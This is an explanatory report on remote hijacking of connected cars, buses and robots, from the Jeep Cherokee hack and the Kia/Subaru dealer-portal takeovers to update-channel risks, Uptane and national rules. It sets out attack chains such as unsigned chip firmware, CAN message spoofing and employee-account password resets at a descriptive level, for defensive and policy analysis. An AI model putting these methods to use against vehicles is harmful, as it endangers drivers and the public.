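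The pair compared many car designs on paper to choose a target for a remote attack. *Cyber Security Experts Name Most Hackable Cars* (2014) reports that they ranked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee as the most hackable, although they had not yet hacked any car on the list. They bought a Cherokee, partly because they could afford it.

The Jeep's radio ran a service that accepted commands without a password. At first the researchers could reach it only over the car's own Wi-Fi, which has a range of about 32 metres. They then found that it was also open on Sprint's mobile network, which connected the cars. Sprint let any device on its network contact any other, which the researchers had not expected. Valasek confirmed this by connecting from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St. Louis.

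By taking over the radio, the two researchers could control the music and air conditioning and see the car's location, but they could not control the brakes. The radio's main processor could not send messages on the CAN bus, but a second chip could. The main processor could replace that chip's software, and nothing checked that the new version was genuine. After studying the chip for several weeks, the researchers installed a modified version. They could then turn the steering wheel, disable the brakes and stop the engine, though mostly at low speed, because many of the Jeep's computers ignore maintenance commands above 5 to 10 mph. But in a demonstration for Wired, they cut the transmission of a Jeep while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway.

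### How many Jeeps were exposed?

Valasek and Miller scanned Sprint's network for the open service without breaking into any of the cars that answered. One session found 2,695 vehicles and 21 duplicates. Ecologists use repeat sightings like these to estimate animal populations, since few repeats suggest a large population. If two samples contain M and C animals, and R animals appear in both, one estimate of the total is:

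N ≈ (M − 1)(C − 1) / (R − 2)

The researchers used 2,695 for both samples and 21 for the repeats, which gives about 382,000 vehicles with a standard deviation of about 89,000. They therefore published a range of 292,000 to 471,000.

Fiat Chrysler, the maker, later recalled 1.4 million vehicles, more than 11 standard deviations above the estimate. Valasek and Miller admit that their figure was "a bit low". Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the assumptions were probably wrong. The formula assumes that every car is equally likely to appear in the scan. But a car that is switched off won't respond, while one on the road all day may appear repeatedly, which makes the population look smaller than it is. The recall may also have included cars that the scan could never have reached.

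The researchers also warn that someone could have written a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and they ask readers not to do so. Each infected car could have searched for others and infected them without the driver doing anything. If the number of infected cars had doubled every ten minutes, a worm would have spread from one car to 1.4 million in about three and a half hours. That rate is only illustrative, and cars that were switched off would have slowed the spread.

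### Two years of repairs

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about the open service in October 2014 and about the mobile connection in May 2015. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before Wired's article. According to FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American arm, the carrier closed off the service nationwide on 23 July, though Valasek and Miller give 24 July. The company said this removed the known long-range risk and that it knew of no real intrusion into any of its vehicles. NHTSA still asked for a safety recall. According to the recall notice, reproduced in Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Chrysler (fca Us, Llc)*, the carrier's block might not cover every vehicle and would not close other ways in.

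FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) covers 1,416,903 vehicles but lists the estimated share with the defect as only 1%. That figure is odd because the flaw was in software that the affected radios shared.

Owners had to install this repair from a USB stick or visit a dealer, since Fiat Chrysler did not send it over the air. The table combines the progress figures in FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016 and 2017).

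| Date of report | Vehicles repaired | Share of recalled vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98.2% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

Two years after the demonstration, about 19,000 vehicles still had no recorded repair, but the carrier had tested and applied its block in only a couple of days. The carrier could shut intruders out of nearly all the Jeeps because they shared one network, which was also why an intruder could reach so many of them.

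### Tesla, Nissan and the hacking contests

In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, applied the brakes of a moving Tesla Model S from 12 miles away. The attack required the car to first join a hostile Wi-Fi network nearby and use its web browser. Tesla sent out an over-the-air fix within ten days and began requiring valid signatures on the software inside its cars. The following year Keen bypassed the signature check and took control of a Model X, and Tesla issued another update.

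At least one car built after the mid-2010s has had these problems too. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that PCAutomotive, a security testing firm, took over a Leaf made in 2020. The researchers entered through Bluetooth and moved from the entertainment system into the car's other networks, according to New Mobility News' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025). They worked for over a year, used parts from eBay and a junkyard, and combined 11 flaws, according to CyberInsider's *Nissan Leaf Remotely Hacked via Bluetooth and DNS Attack*.

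Researchers who hacked a 2020 Nissan Leaf could turn its steering wheel while the car was moving. Reports conflict on the brakes. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* lists braking among the controls they gained, while Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) says they controlled neither the brakes nor the throttle. TechSpot also notes that the attack needs some action by the user. The attacker has to start within Bluetooth range, so taking over a fleet this way would be slow. Nissan had not said whether it had fixed or would fix the flaws, according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers demonstrate Nissan Leaf electric vehicle vulnerable to remote hacking, takeover*.

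Hacking contests suggest that there are still many ways to break into car systems. At Pwn2Own Automotive in Tokyo in January 2026, entrants demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws in three days and won just over $1 million. The targets were mainly entertainment systems and chargers for electric cars. One team took over a Tesla's entertainment system through a USB port, which requires someone to be inside the car. Most entries in such contests don't come close to controlling the brakes.

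### Sending commands through a website

Many owners can unlock or start their car from a phone. The phone sends a request to the maker's server, which checks that the account matches the car and sends the command to the car over the mobile network. The car accepts the command because it came from the server, so an intruder who gets past the server's checks doesn't need a flaw in the car.

In June 2024 Sam Curry and four other security researchers found that they could register as dealers on Kia's dealer website, although they were not dealers. A dealer account could change who had access to a car. Curry says in *Hacking Kia* that the group could start from a licence plate and take over a car's account in about 30 seconds, whether or not the owner paid for Kia's connected services. The owner received no warning.

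On most recent models, they could find the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it, and sound the horn. Some models also let them see through the cameras, while many older ones revealed only their location. Stopping a car this way normally means ending a remote start, and Curry does not claim to have switched off a car in motion. SecurityWeek reported the flaw in *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*. Kia received the report on 11 June and said on 14 August that it had fixed the problem. It also confirmed that nobody had misused the flaw.

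Five months later, Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar weakness at Subaru. The customer app was well protected, so they looked for employee websites. One let anyone who knew an employee's email address reset that employee's password, then remove the second login check in their own browser. Curry reports in *Hacking Subaru* that the account gave access to almost any Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. The pair could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate cars, and retrieve a year of each car's movements to within five metres. They tested this by unlocking a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification.

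Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the report, and Curry published the details in January 2025. CyberInsider's *Subaru Flaw Allowed Remote Control of Millions of Cars in the US* also puts the number of cars in the millions. Curry thinks such systems are hard to secure because employees have very broad access as part of their normal work. An employee in Texas can look up a car in California without setting off any alarm.

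The case affecting the most vehicles involves Spireon, a company whose tracking devices customers add to their vehicles. *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* describes how Curry's group gained administrator access to Spireon's systems in 2022. This access would have let the group send commands to an estimated 15.5 million vehicles, disable their starters and replace the software on the tracking devices. Spireon's customers included police and ambulance services in several large cities, so disabling starters could have endangered people even without control of the steering.

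The same project found flaws at many carmakers, including Honda, Nissan, Hyundai and Porsche. It began by accident, when Curry and his friends were experimenting with the app for electric scooters on a university campus. The horns and headlights of all the scooters came on for 15 minutes.

An attacker who can reach every car may still need time to take control of them all. At 30 seconds per car, an attacker would need almost a year to take over a million Kias one after another. A program that ran 1,000 takeovers in parallel would need just over eight hours, if the attacker had the licence plates, Kia's servers could handle the requests and nobody at Kia noticed. An attack through Spireon's administrator account would have been quicker, because the account already had authority over every device.

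### Has anyone had both reach and control?

| Demonstration | Vehicles exposed | Deepest control shown | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet, 2010–11 | Millions, according to Wired | Brakes and engine | Nearly five years |
| Jeep, 2015 | 1.4 million recalled | Steering and brakes, mostly at low speed | Carrier's block within days, software over two years |
| Tesla, 2016 | Cars that joined a hostile Wi-Fi network | Brakes while moving | Over-the-air update within ten days |
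| Spireon, 2022 | 15.5 million | Preventing vehicles from starting | Changes to Spireon's systems |
| Kia, 2024 | Millions | Starting, unlocking, locating | About two months |
| Subaru, 2024 | Millions | Starting, unlocking, locating | Less than a day |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | One nearby car at a time | Steering while moving | Not announced |

None of these teams showed safety-critical control (steering, braking or propulsion) over millions of cars. The Chevrolet and Jeep cases came close, because researchers controlled a test car's brakes through an entry point that a very large number of vehicles shared. But the researchers took over only their own cars. Valasek and Miller say they can't be certain that every vehicle their scan found was vulnerable, and they worked out the steering and braking commands for only one model.

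The lack of a demonstrated remote takeover of many cars is weak evidence that one is impossible. Breaking into a stranger's car is illegal and dangerous, so an honest researcher stops after one or two test cars. A criminal or a hostile government would not have to stop there, but would still need to get past the remaining safeguards on each model.

### What protects the brakes?

Carmakers often put entertainment and driving systems on separate internal networks so that a hacked radio can't send messages to the brakes. This works only if nothing connects the two networks, and the Jeep's radio was on both.

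Where some connection is necessary, a computer called a gateway can pass approved messages and block the rest. An attacker who can change the gateway's software can also change what it lets through. Keen did this to the Tesla in 2016. The chip in the Jeep's radio that could send CAN messages played a similar role and failed in the same way.

Signed software is meant to prevent this, since a computer that checks signatures should reject an attacker's version. The Jeep's chip didn't check signatures. Tesla's cars did by 2017, but Keen found a way around the check. PCAutomotive also bypassed the Leaf's secure boot, a check at start-up that the software is genuine. CyberInsider lists that flaw with an identifier from 2017, three years before Nissan built the car, so an old flaw in a bought-in part can weaken a new vehicle.

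The brake and steering computers can also check the messages they receive. Valasek and Miller found that the Prius acted on whichever braking message arrived more often, so they could override the real one by sending a false one more frequently. The Jeep switched off its collision prevention when messages conflicted. The researchers got round a similar check on the steering by first stopping the car's real parking computer from sending messages, which they could do only at low speed. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, said that Fiat Chrysler's safety systems would mitigate such an attack but not completely prevent it.

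Differences between models are another obstacle. A command that turns a Jeep's wheel may do nothing in a Ford, so an attacker has to repeat much of the work for each design. But carmakers put the same parts in many models. In their 2014 ranking, Valasek and Miller placed the Dodge Viper among the three least hackable cars. A year later, their scan found the same model with the same open service as the Jeep. An intruder could have tried to get in through that service, though the Viper's brakes may have been harder to reach.

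These layers make an attack much harder. If a car had four of them and each independently stopped nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 would get through. If every car were different, the attacker would face those odds again with each one. But in a fleet with the same hardware and software, a method that works on one car will probably work on the rest. Extra layers therefore do far more to prevent a first success than to limit the number of cars at risk after it.

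### Why driverless cars are different

Intruders could not steer cars through the Kia and Subaru websites because the websites had no steering command. A maker's server offers a fixed set of commands, such as unlock, start and locate, and an intruder with a stolen account can use only those. This limit is probably the best protection that ordinary cars have against mass hijacking, and it works even if an intruder gets in.

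A robotaxi accepts more kinds of remote command. The operator's servers send it destinations, and at some companies remote staff can move it slowly. An intruder with a staff account might be able to gather cars in one street or prompt them to pull onto a shoulder. The cars would still use their own sensors to avoid obstacles, unless the intruder also got into their driving software, perhaps through the operator's update servers.

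Separation inside the vehicle is also harder to achieve. Engineers can try to cut a radio off from the brakes because it doesn't need to reach them, but the computer that runs an automated driving system must control the steering, brakes and throttle at every speed. In 2019, Keen took over the driver-assistance computer in a Tesla and steered the car with a wireless game controller. In a driverless car, an intruder who reached the driving computer would already be past the gateway, and nobody would be at the wheel to brake.

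A robotaxi company can inspect its cars at a depot every day and remove connections that private owners would want, such as an open web browser. It also has far fewer cars to protect than Fiat Chrysler did, with a few thousand in a few cities. But its cars are more alike than the 1.4 million vehicles in the Jeep recall, which came from several brands and three model years.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

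Criminals have already disabled cars remotely through a web account. In Austin, Texas, in 2010, more than 100 drivers found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. They had bought the cars from the same dealership, which had fitted each one with a device that could immobilise it if the buyer fell behind on payments. The dealership's staff at first thought the cars had mechanical faults. Police later arrested a former employee, who they said had used a colleague's login. The password still worked, so he did not need to exploit a technical flaw.

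An outsider can also cause trouble through a taxi company's servers, without any access to the cars. In September 2022 someone placed false orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same address in Moscow, causing a traffic jam. Those taxis had human drivers, who could see that something was wrong and leave, whereas driverless cars might have kept waiting for passengers.

Thieves have gained deeper access to vehicles, but only from close by. Some use radio equipment to extend the signal of a key inside the owner's house. Others connect a device to the wiring behind a headlight and send false messages on the CAN bus, so that the car unlocks and starts. The university researchers pointed out this weakness in the CAN bus in 2010, and criminals have since sold devices that exploit it. These methods are of little use for hijacking a fleet, because a thief has to visit each car.

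None of these attacks steered or braked a moving car. One likely reason is that a thief can resell a stolen car and might collect a ransom for a disabled fleet, but earns nothing from a crash. That is less reassuring about an attacker who wants to cause harm, such as a state at war, which could find a way in and save it for later. The reports that nobody had exploited the Jeep, Kia and Subaru flaws come mostly from the companies themselves. Owners could have done little to check these reports, because the Kia and Subaru takeovers gave them no sign that anything had happened.

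### Could AI make these flaws easier to find?

Much of the protection described here comes from the tedious work an attacker has to do. Valasek and Miller needed several weeks to understand one chip's software, and PCAutomotive needed over a year for one car. Website flaws took less time. Curry's group learned how Kia's dealer commands worked after a few hours of reading the site's code. An AI system that reads code quickly would shorten this work and could try many carmakers at once.

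AI systems can already find new flaws in ordinary software. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 18 flaws in widely used open-source programs, not counting those the organisers had planted. That result doesn't directly apply to cars, because the contest systems had the source code. Someone attacking a car usually has only the finished program, has to extract it from a chip and needs a real vehicle to test whether a message turns the wheel.

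AI will probably speed up attacks on websites sooner than attacks on brakes, because a dealer portal is an ordinary web application that an attacker can probe from anywhere without buying a car. Attacks on safety-critical controls may speed up later, if AI makes it much easier to adapt a method from one model to the next. The weeks of work per model that limited Valasek and Miller to a single Jeep would then protect other models much less. Defenders can use the same tools, and a company can fix a flaw in its own servers quickly, as Subaru did in under a day. Fixing a flaw in the car's own chips is slower if the repair has to reach each vehicle on a USB stick, as it did with the Jeep.

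## Can the maker's own update channel be turned against the fleet?

Intruders on the Kia and Subaru websites could send only a fixed list of commands, none of which controlled the steering. A maker's update channel is designed to replace the software in every vehicle, including the steering and braking software on many newer cars. Someone who controlled the channel could therefore add new commands and use them.

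A malicious update would also stay on the cars after the maker had shut the intruder out, and if it blocked further updates, mechanics might have to repair each car by hand. It would reach every customer's car in about two days if it spread at the pace of Rivian's mistaken update in 2023. Nobody is known to have attacked a fleet of road vehicles this way.

### Who could misuse it?

An insider already has some of the access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get, and may need only a motive. In 2020 a Russian man offered a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The worker reported the offer, and the man later pleaded guilty. He wanted data he could hold to ransom, but someone could offer a similar bribe to an employee who works on the update servers.

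Makers also buy software from suppliers, and sometimes the update service itself. A compromised supplier could add harmful code to a product that the maker then signs unknowingly, or expose several makers at once. Experts working with Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county, found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose clients include the bus maker Yutong. The provider has since fixed them.

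Finally, a government could order a maker to misuse its own update channel. The maker's staff would use the maker's keys, so nobody would have to break in.

Makers have disabled their own machines before. Norway's public transport association, Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), gives the example of the American maker John Deere, which remotely shut down combine harvesters that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine and taken to Chechnya. In Poland, trains built by Newag stopped working after visits to a competitor's workshop. Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата* reports that Polish hackers found undocumented remote access in the trains and a way to simulate faults. Newag has denied sabotaging them.

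### The breach of Tesla's fleet server

Jason Hughes sold parts from salvaged Teslas and looked for security flaws on the side. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, in March 2017 he combined several small flaws to reach stored copies of Tesla's servers. One was a copy of Mothership, the server that exchanges commands and diagnostic data with every Tesla. He studied it and found that the real Mothership did not properly check which car a message came from. With a car's identification number, which he could get from a Tesla database, he could pass as that car, read its data and send it commands.

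Hughes emailed Tesla's head of software security, Aaron Sigel, who phoned him within minutes. Hughes, who was at home in North Carolina, asked for the number of a car near Sigel in California, then moved that car remotely. He used Summon, a feature that lets owners move an empty car a few dozen feet forwards or backwards.

Tesla had sold roughly 200,000 cars by then, though not all had Summon. An attacker with the same access could have located every car and made many of them roll out of parking spaces at once, perhaps into traffic. Summon was slow and used sensors to stop for obstacles, so the likely result would have been blocked streets and minor collisions. Electrek does not claim that Hughes could install new software, which would probably have required Tesla's signing key as well.

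His access therefore let him send commands but not updates. This is still the closest anyone is known to have come to controlling how cars move across a whole fleet, though he moved only one car.

Tesla's engineers fixed the main flaw within hours and the other flaws in the chain within days. The company paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum. That July, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of his biggest concerns, and joked that someone might send every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island.

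Tesla's account has since changed. In 2026 its vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, told a Senate committee that nobody had ever been able to take over its vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* calls this false, citing both Hughes and the 2016 braking attack by Keen Security Lab. Moravy also said the driving controls sit in a central layer that nobody can access from outside.

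Moravy may have meant that no criminal has done it, and Electrek agrees there is no evidence that one has. But a protected central layer would not have stopped Hughes, because he sent a legitimate command and the car's own software did the driving. In 2017 such a command could move a car a few dozen feet, but a robotaxi that accepts a false destination might drive across a city.

### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

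In 2025 Ruter took two electric buses into a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. Ruter wanted to know whether someone could use the buses for surveillance or interfere with them remotely.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus that Ruter also tested could not receive wireless updates.

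The test compared a new design with an older one, so it is weak evidence about Chinese and European makers in general. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that Mercedes has introduced wireless updates on its new eIntouro bus.

Ruter found no sign that Yutong had ever interfered with a bus. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. Movia, which organises bus services in and around Copenhagen, inferred from this that nobody could drive the bus remotely, according to Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). That inference is reasonable for steering through traffic, but cutting the power does not require a camera. A social media post reproduced in Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* claimed that Yutong could detonate its buses, but Ruter's published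 findings contain no such claim.

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". It said the connected unit has no link to the brakes or steering, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*. EVMagz reports that Yutong also said operators can use some remote functions, such as heating a bus before service, but that the company itself has no access to those systems.

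Much of this reply does not address Ruter's claim, which was about the battery and power supply. Cutting a bus's power will stop it even if nobody can control its brakes or steering remotely. Ruter and Yutong disagree about whether Yutong could cut the power, and only a test of the power controls on a real bus could settle that.

The Yutong bus has only one path between the outside world and its critical systems, so Ruter can put a firewall there and cut the bus off if necessary. Ruter can also hold back updates and inspect them before they reach the bus. Checking a finished program for hidden functions is slow and uncertain, so the delay may be more useful than the inspection. Ruter could use it to update a few buses first and watch them, as a careful maker does, although every bus would wait longer for security fixes.

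Ruter compares today's buses to cars from 2016 and expects the single path to disappear as makers add driver assistance and automation. After that, isolating a bus will be much harder.

### Reactions in Denmark, Britain and Australia

Movia had asked Denmark's civil protection agency, SAMSIK, about Chinese buses two months before Ruter published its results. SAMSIK replied on 3 September 2025 that it knew of no case of anyone remotely disabling an electric bus. But it advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component that the buses share could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet, whoever made the component.

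Movia depends heavily on Chinese-made buses. In November 2025, Yutong had made 262 of the 613 electric buses Movia needed for its daily service, or 43%. With the two other Chinese makers, BYD and Golden Dragon, the share was 69%, and Movia expects it to reach 80% by summer 2027. Movia can't demand different buses during a contract, and some of its contracts could run until 2041.

In September 2026 Movia released a risk assessment of Chinese and European makers by the consultancy EY. EY described the risks as real but manageable and found no grounds for treating Chinese buses as generally less secure, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026), a Swedish trade report. Movia plans to require more openness about remote access and updates, fast incident reporting and a way to disconnect functions, for example by removing the SIM card.

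EY assessed Yutong from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). In The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, Yutong cites its high marks from EY as evidence that its buses are safe. The assessment can show that Yutong has described sound procedures for updates, but it can't rule out a function that Yutong has not disclosed. Ruter's examination of a Yutong bus is better evidence on whether such a function exists, though it covered only one bus.

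Britain's transport department and National Cyber Security Centre also investigated, because about 700 Yutong buses run in Britain. Press accounts agree that remote shutdown is "technically possible" and that nobody found evidence of it happening. DonanımHaber attributes the phrase to the Centre, while Money.bg credits unnamed experts. The government does not plan to block the buses. Money.bg adds that removing the SIM card can disrupt other systems on a bus, so Movia's proposed safeguard may have a drawback.

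In Australia in September 2026, the security company Fortify Labs used its own BYD Shark 6 to try to show, for a television documentary, what a maker's access could do to a car. It installed software on the car's entertainment system by hand and then operated it remotely. For some effects, such as switching off the lights and starting the wipers, it attached a small computer to the car's internal wiring to imitate a compromised control unit. Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026) reports that BYD objected to this.

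BYD has a point, because the demonstration never used BYD's servers and so can't show what BYD can do through them. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) calls the demonstration a simulation and assumes from the start that a maker can reach its cars and run commands on them. Fortify Labs also credits BYD with separating the car's systems well enough to keep the Fortify researchers away from the cameras, and argues that the risk applies to makers from every country.

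### How Uptane divides the power to update

The simplest signed-update systems use one signing key, and anyone who steals it can send any software to every car. Uptane, an update design that is now an open standard, avoids this. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They assumed that attackers would eventually break into some of a maker's servers, and tried to limit what a single theft could achieve.

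Uptane divides the signing between four roles, each with its own keys:

- Root vouches for the keys of the other roles and replaces any that someone steals.
- Targets signs a description of each software file, including a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- Snapshot signs a list of the descriptions that are current, so that an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
- Timestamp signs a short, frequently renewed notice of the latest list, so that an attacker can't hide a new release for long.

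The maker also runs two repositories of signed information. The image repository describes all the software the maker has released. Its most important keys stay offline, and a person has to fetch them to sign a release. The director repository specifies which files each car should install. It has to respond to cars all day, so its keys are online and easier to steal.

To get an update, a car sends the director a signed list of the software it has, and the director replies with signed instructions. The car's main computer then fetches the descriptions from the image repository. It checks that the signatures are valid, that nothing has expired or gone back to an older version, and that the director and the repository describe exactly the same file. If everything passes, it sends the file to the control unit that needs it, such as the one for the brakes. Before installing the file, a powerful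 unit repeats all the checks, but a simple one may check only the director's signature.

| What the attacker has stolen | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Image repository's Timestamp key | Hold up new releases for a while |
| Director's keys | Withhold updates, or send genuine files in a harmful combination |
| Image repository's offline Targets keys | Sign malicious software, but not get cars to install it |
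| One supplier's signing key and the director's keys | Install malicious software on that supplier's units |
| Director's keys and the image repository's signing keys | Install any software on every car |

An attacker who steals the ordinary signing keys of only one Uptane repository therefore can't install new malicious software, but one who steals both sets can. The simple control units are more exposed because only the car's main computer checks the image repository for them. If an attacker has taken over that computer and has the director's keys, those units will accept any software.

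A maker can guard against key theft by requiring more than one person to sign each release. Suppose, for illustration, that three employees hold keys, any two of them can approve a release, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing a key or taking a bribe. If the three risks are independent, an attacker gets two keys about once in 3,400 years, compared with once in 100 years for a single key. If a tenth of each person's risk comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a break-in at the office where they keep their keys, the figure drops to about once in 800 years, so keeping the keys in separate places protects the fleet much better.

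Uptane cannot detect whether the software a maker signs is harmful. In 2020 the network software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had added code to its product before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version. Uptane would not have caught that. It also would not have stopped Hughes from using Summon, because a command is not a software update. Uptane cannot stop a maker from sending harmful software on a government's orders either, because the maker has all the keys.

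In principle, a bus company could run the director repository itself, so that the maker could not install anything without the company's consent. But the maker also writes the software that checks the updates, and could leave itself a way to bypass the check. Ruter's firewall is a better defence against a dishonest maker because Ruter controls it.

### What the rules require

In the European Union, UN Regulations 155 and 156 have covered new models since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires a maker to show an approval authority that it manages security risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from its suppliers and servers. The maker must also watch for attacks and report on them at least once a year. The threats it must consider include staff who abuse their access and attackers who compromise the update process.

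Regulation 156 requires makers to protect updates against tampering, keep records of which software each vehicle type uses, and assess before release whether an update affects anything the authority has approved.

Neither regulation requires Uptane or any other specific design, and neither addresses whether a government could give the maker orders. A bus can comply with both and still allow the kind of access that Ruter found, because the regulations are meant to secure that access, not remove it. Yutong says dozens of its models have approval under Regulation 155.

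The United States, by contrast, regulates by ownership. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars the sale of cars whose software for connectivity or automated driving comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Carmakers under such control can't sell new connected cars in the country, even if they build them there.

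Under an exemption in the US rule, carmakers may keep using software from before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or changes it after that date. The rule thus treats the ability to change software later as a greater danger than the origin of the existing code. The rule covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it would not apply to a Yutong city bus.

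China supervises the updates themselves. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules for connected cars. Makers must register their over-the-air updates with the authorities, need approval for updates that involve automated driving, and may not use an update to conceal a defect. Two mandatory Chinese standards, similar in scope to the UN regulations, have applied to new models since January 2026. An official who reviews an update in advance might catch a careless change or a hidden recall, but would probably miss carefully disguised malicious code. The rules also don't protect vehicles outside China, such as the buses in Oslo.

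### Does it matter who owns the maker?

Norway is now considering limits of its own, for reasons its transport ministry set out in August 2026 in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026). Norway's National Security Authority believes there is more opportunity for sabotage when nearly all of a bus's production, especially the later stages, takes place in a country that has no security cooperation with Norway. Such countries supplied 41% of Norway's new buses in 2024 and 65% in 2025, according to Mandiner's *Norvégia visszaszorítaná a kínai buszokat* (2026). The ministry worries that an attack on one supplier could disable a large part of the fleet in a crisis, when Norway might need buses to evacuate civilians and move troops.

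The ministry nevertheless considers it unlikely that China would directly attack its own vehicle brands. A maker that sabotaged its customers' buses would lose its export business, which is a strong deterrent in peacetime, though a government at war might accept that loss. Denmark's SAMSIK lists China's 2017 intelligence law among the things a buyer might weigh. The law obliges Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so a company that wanted to refuse might not be able to.

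The ministry wants to advise counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries that Norway cooperates with on security. It also wants to let counties depart from the zero-emission rule where security requires it. It has not proposed a ban. The consultation was due to close on 19 November 2026.

Critics of exclusion reply that ownership does not remove the technical weakness, and the ministry says the weakness could affect any modern bus. The critics' best evidence is Tesla, an American company whose server an outsider used against its cars. Ruter also says its findings apply to connected vehicles in general. *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026) reports that a spokeswoman suggested anyone worried about naivety should look at the country's private cars instead.

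It is also hard to say which buses are Chinese. Ebusco is based in the Netherlands and has mainly European owners, but its buses are assembled in China, mostly from Chinese components. The Chinese company BYD builds buses in Hungary. A rule based on the place of final assembly would favour BYD's Hungarian buses over Ebusco's, although BYD presumably controls the updates for its buses wherever it builds them. If the concern is the update channel, it would make more sense to ask which company holds the signing keys and which government can give it orders.

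Exclusion would also cost money. Movia estimates that European buses would raise its operators' costs by 2.2% to 4.5%, and it has had trouble with late deliveries from European makers.

Both sides have good arguments, but they address different threats. Excluding Chinese makers reduces the risk that Beijing orders a shutdown, which signature checks cannot prevent. It does not protect against an intruder, a bribed employee or a flawed update platform at the maker that wins the contract instead. A firewall under the operator's control helps against all these threats, whoever made the bus, but only if the operator has the skill to run it and the bus has few enough connections to guard.

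Buying from several makers limits how much of the fleet one attack can stop. An operator with three makers has three update channels that someone might break into, so it may suffer more attacks than an operator with one. But each attack would stop about a third of its buses, and the rest could keep a reduced service going.

Another option is to buy vehicles without a wireless update channel. Singapore's transport authority, which has ordered 100 more electric buses from a Yutong consortium, says its existing Yutong buses can't take wireless updates. Mechanics have to update each bus in person, which is slow but leaves an attacker no quick way to reach them all. This is practical for a bus because it has a driver and returns to a depot every night. It would suit a robotaxi less well, because the operator needs wireless links to run the service and to correct a dangerous mistake quickly.

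## Are connected robots easier to hijack than cars?

On the public record, connected robots are easier to hijack than cars. The hacked Kia and Subaru websites had no command for driving a car. Many robots do, because owners want to steer them from a phone, so an intruder who gets past the login check can often move the robot. Strangers have already moved robots this way in people's homes, but no criminal is known to have remotely steered a moving car.

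In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. One in Los Angeles chased a dog while its speaker played hate speech, according to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*. In El Paso, an owner had to cut the power to a vacuum to stop the racist slurs coming from it. It is unclear how many vacuums the hackers reached, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* (2024).

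In February 2026, news outlets reported that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, had accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums. He wanted to steer his own new Romo with a PlayStation controller, and *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he built the software with an AI coding assistant. He then found that he could also see live video and maps from nearly 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Tom's Hardware puts the number at about 6,700, and either figure is larger than Waymo's whole fleet. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that he could also drive them, which he says he tried with a friend.

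The other main cases involve Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids.

| Robots | Made public | Robots within reach | Control available | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums | 2024 | Unknown | Movement, camera, speaker | Blamed reused passwords, promised an update |
| Unitree Go1 dog | March 2025 | 1,919 had connected | Cameras, plus movement if the default password still worked | Withdrew the key over a year after a public warning |
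| Unitree dogs and humanoids | September 2025 | Any within Bluetooth range | Full control of the software | Stopped replying, later promised fixes |
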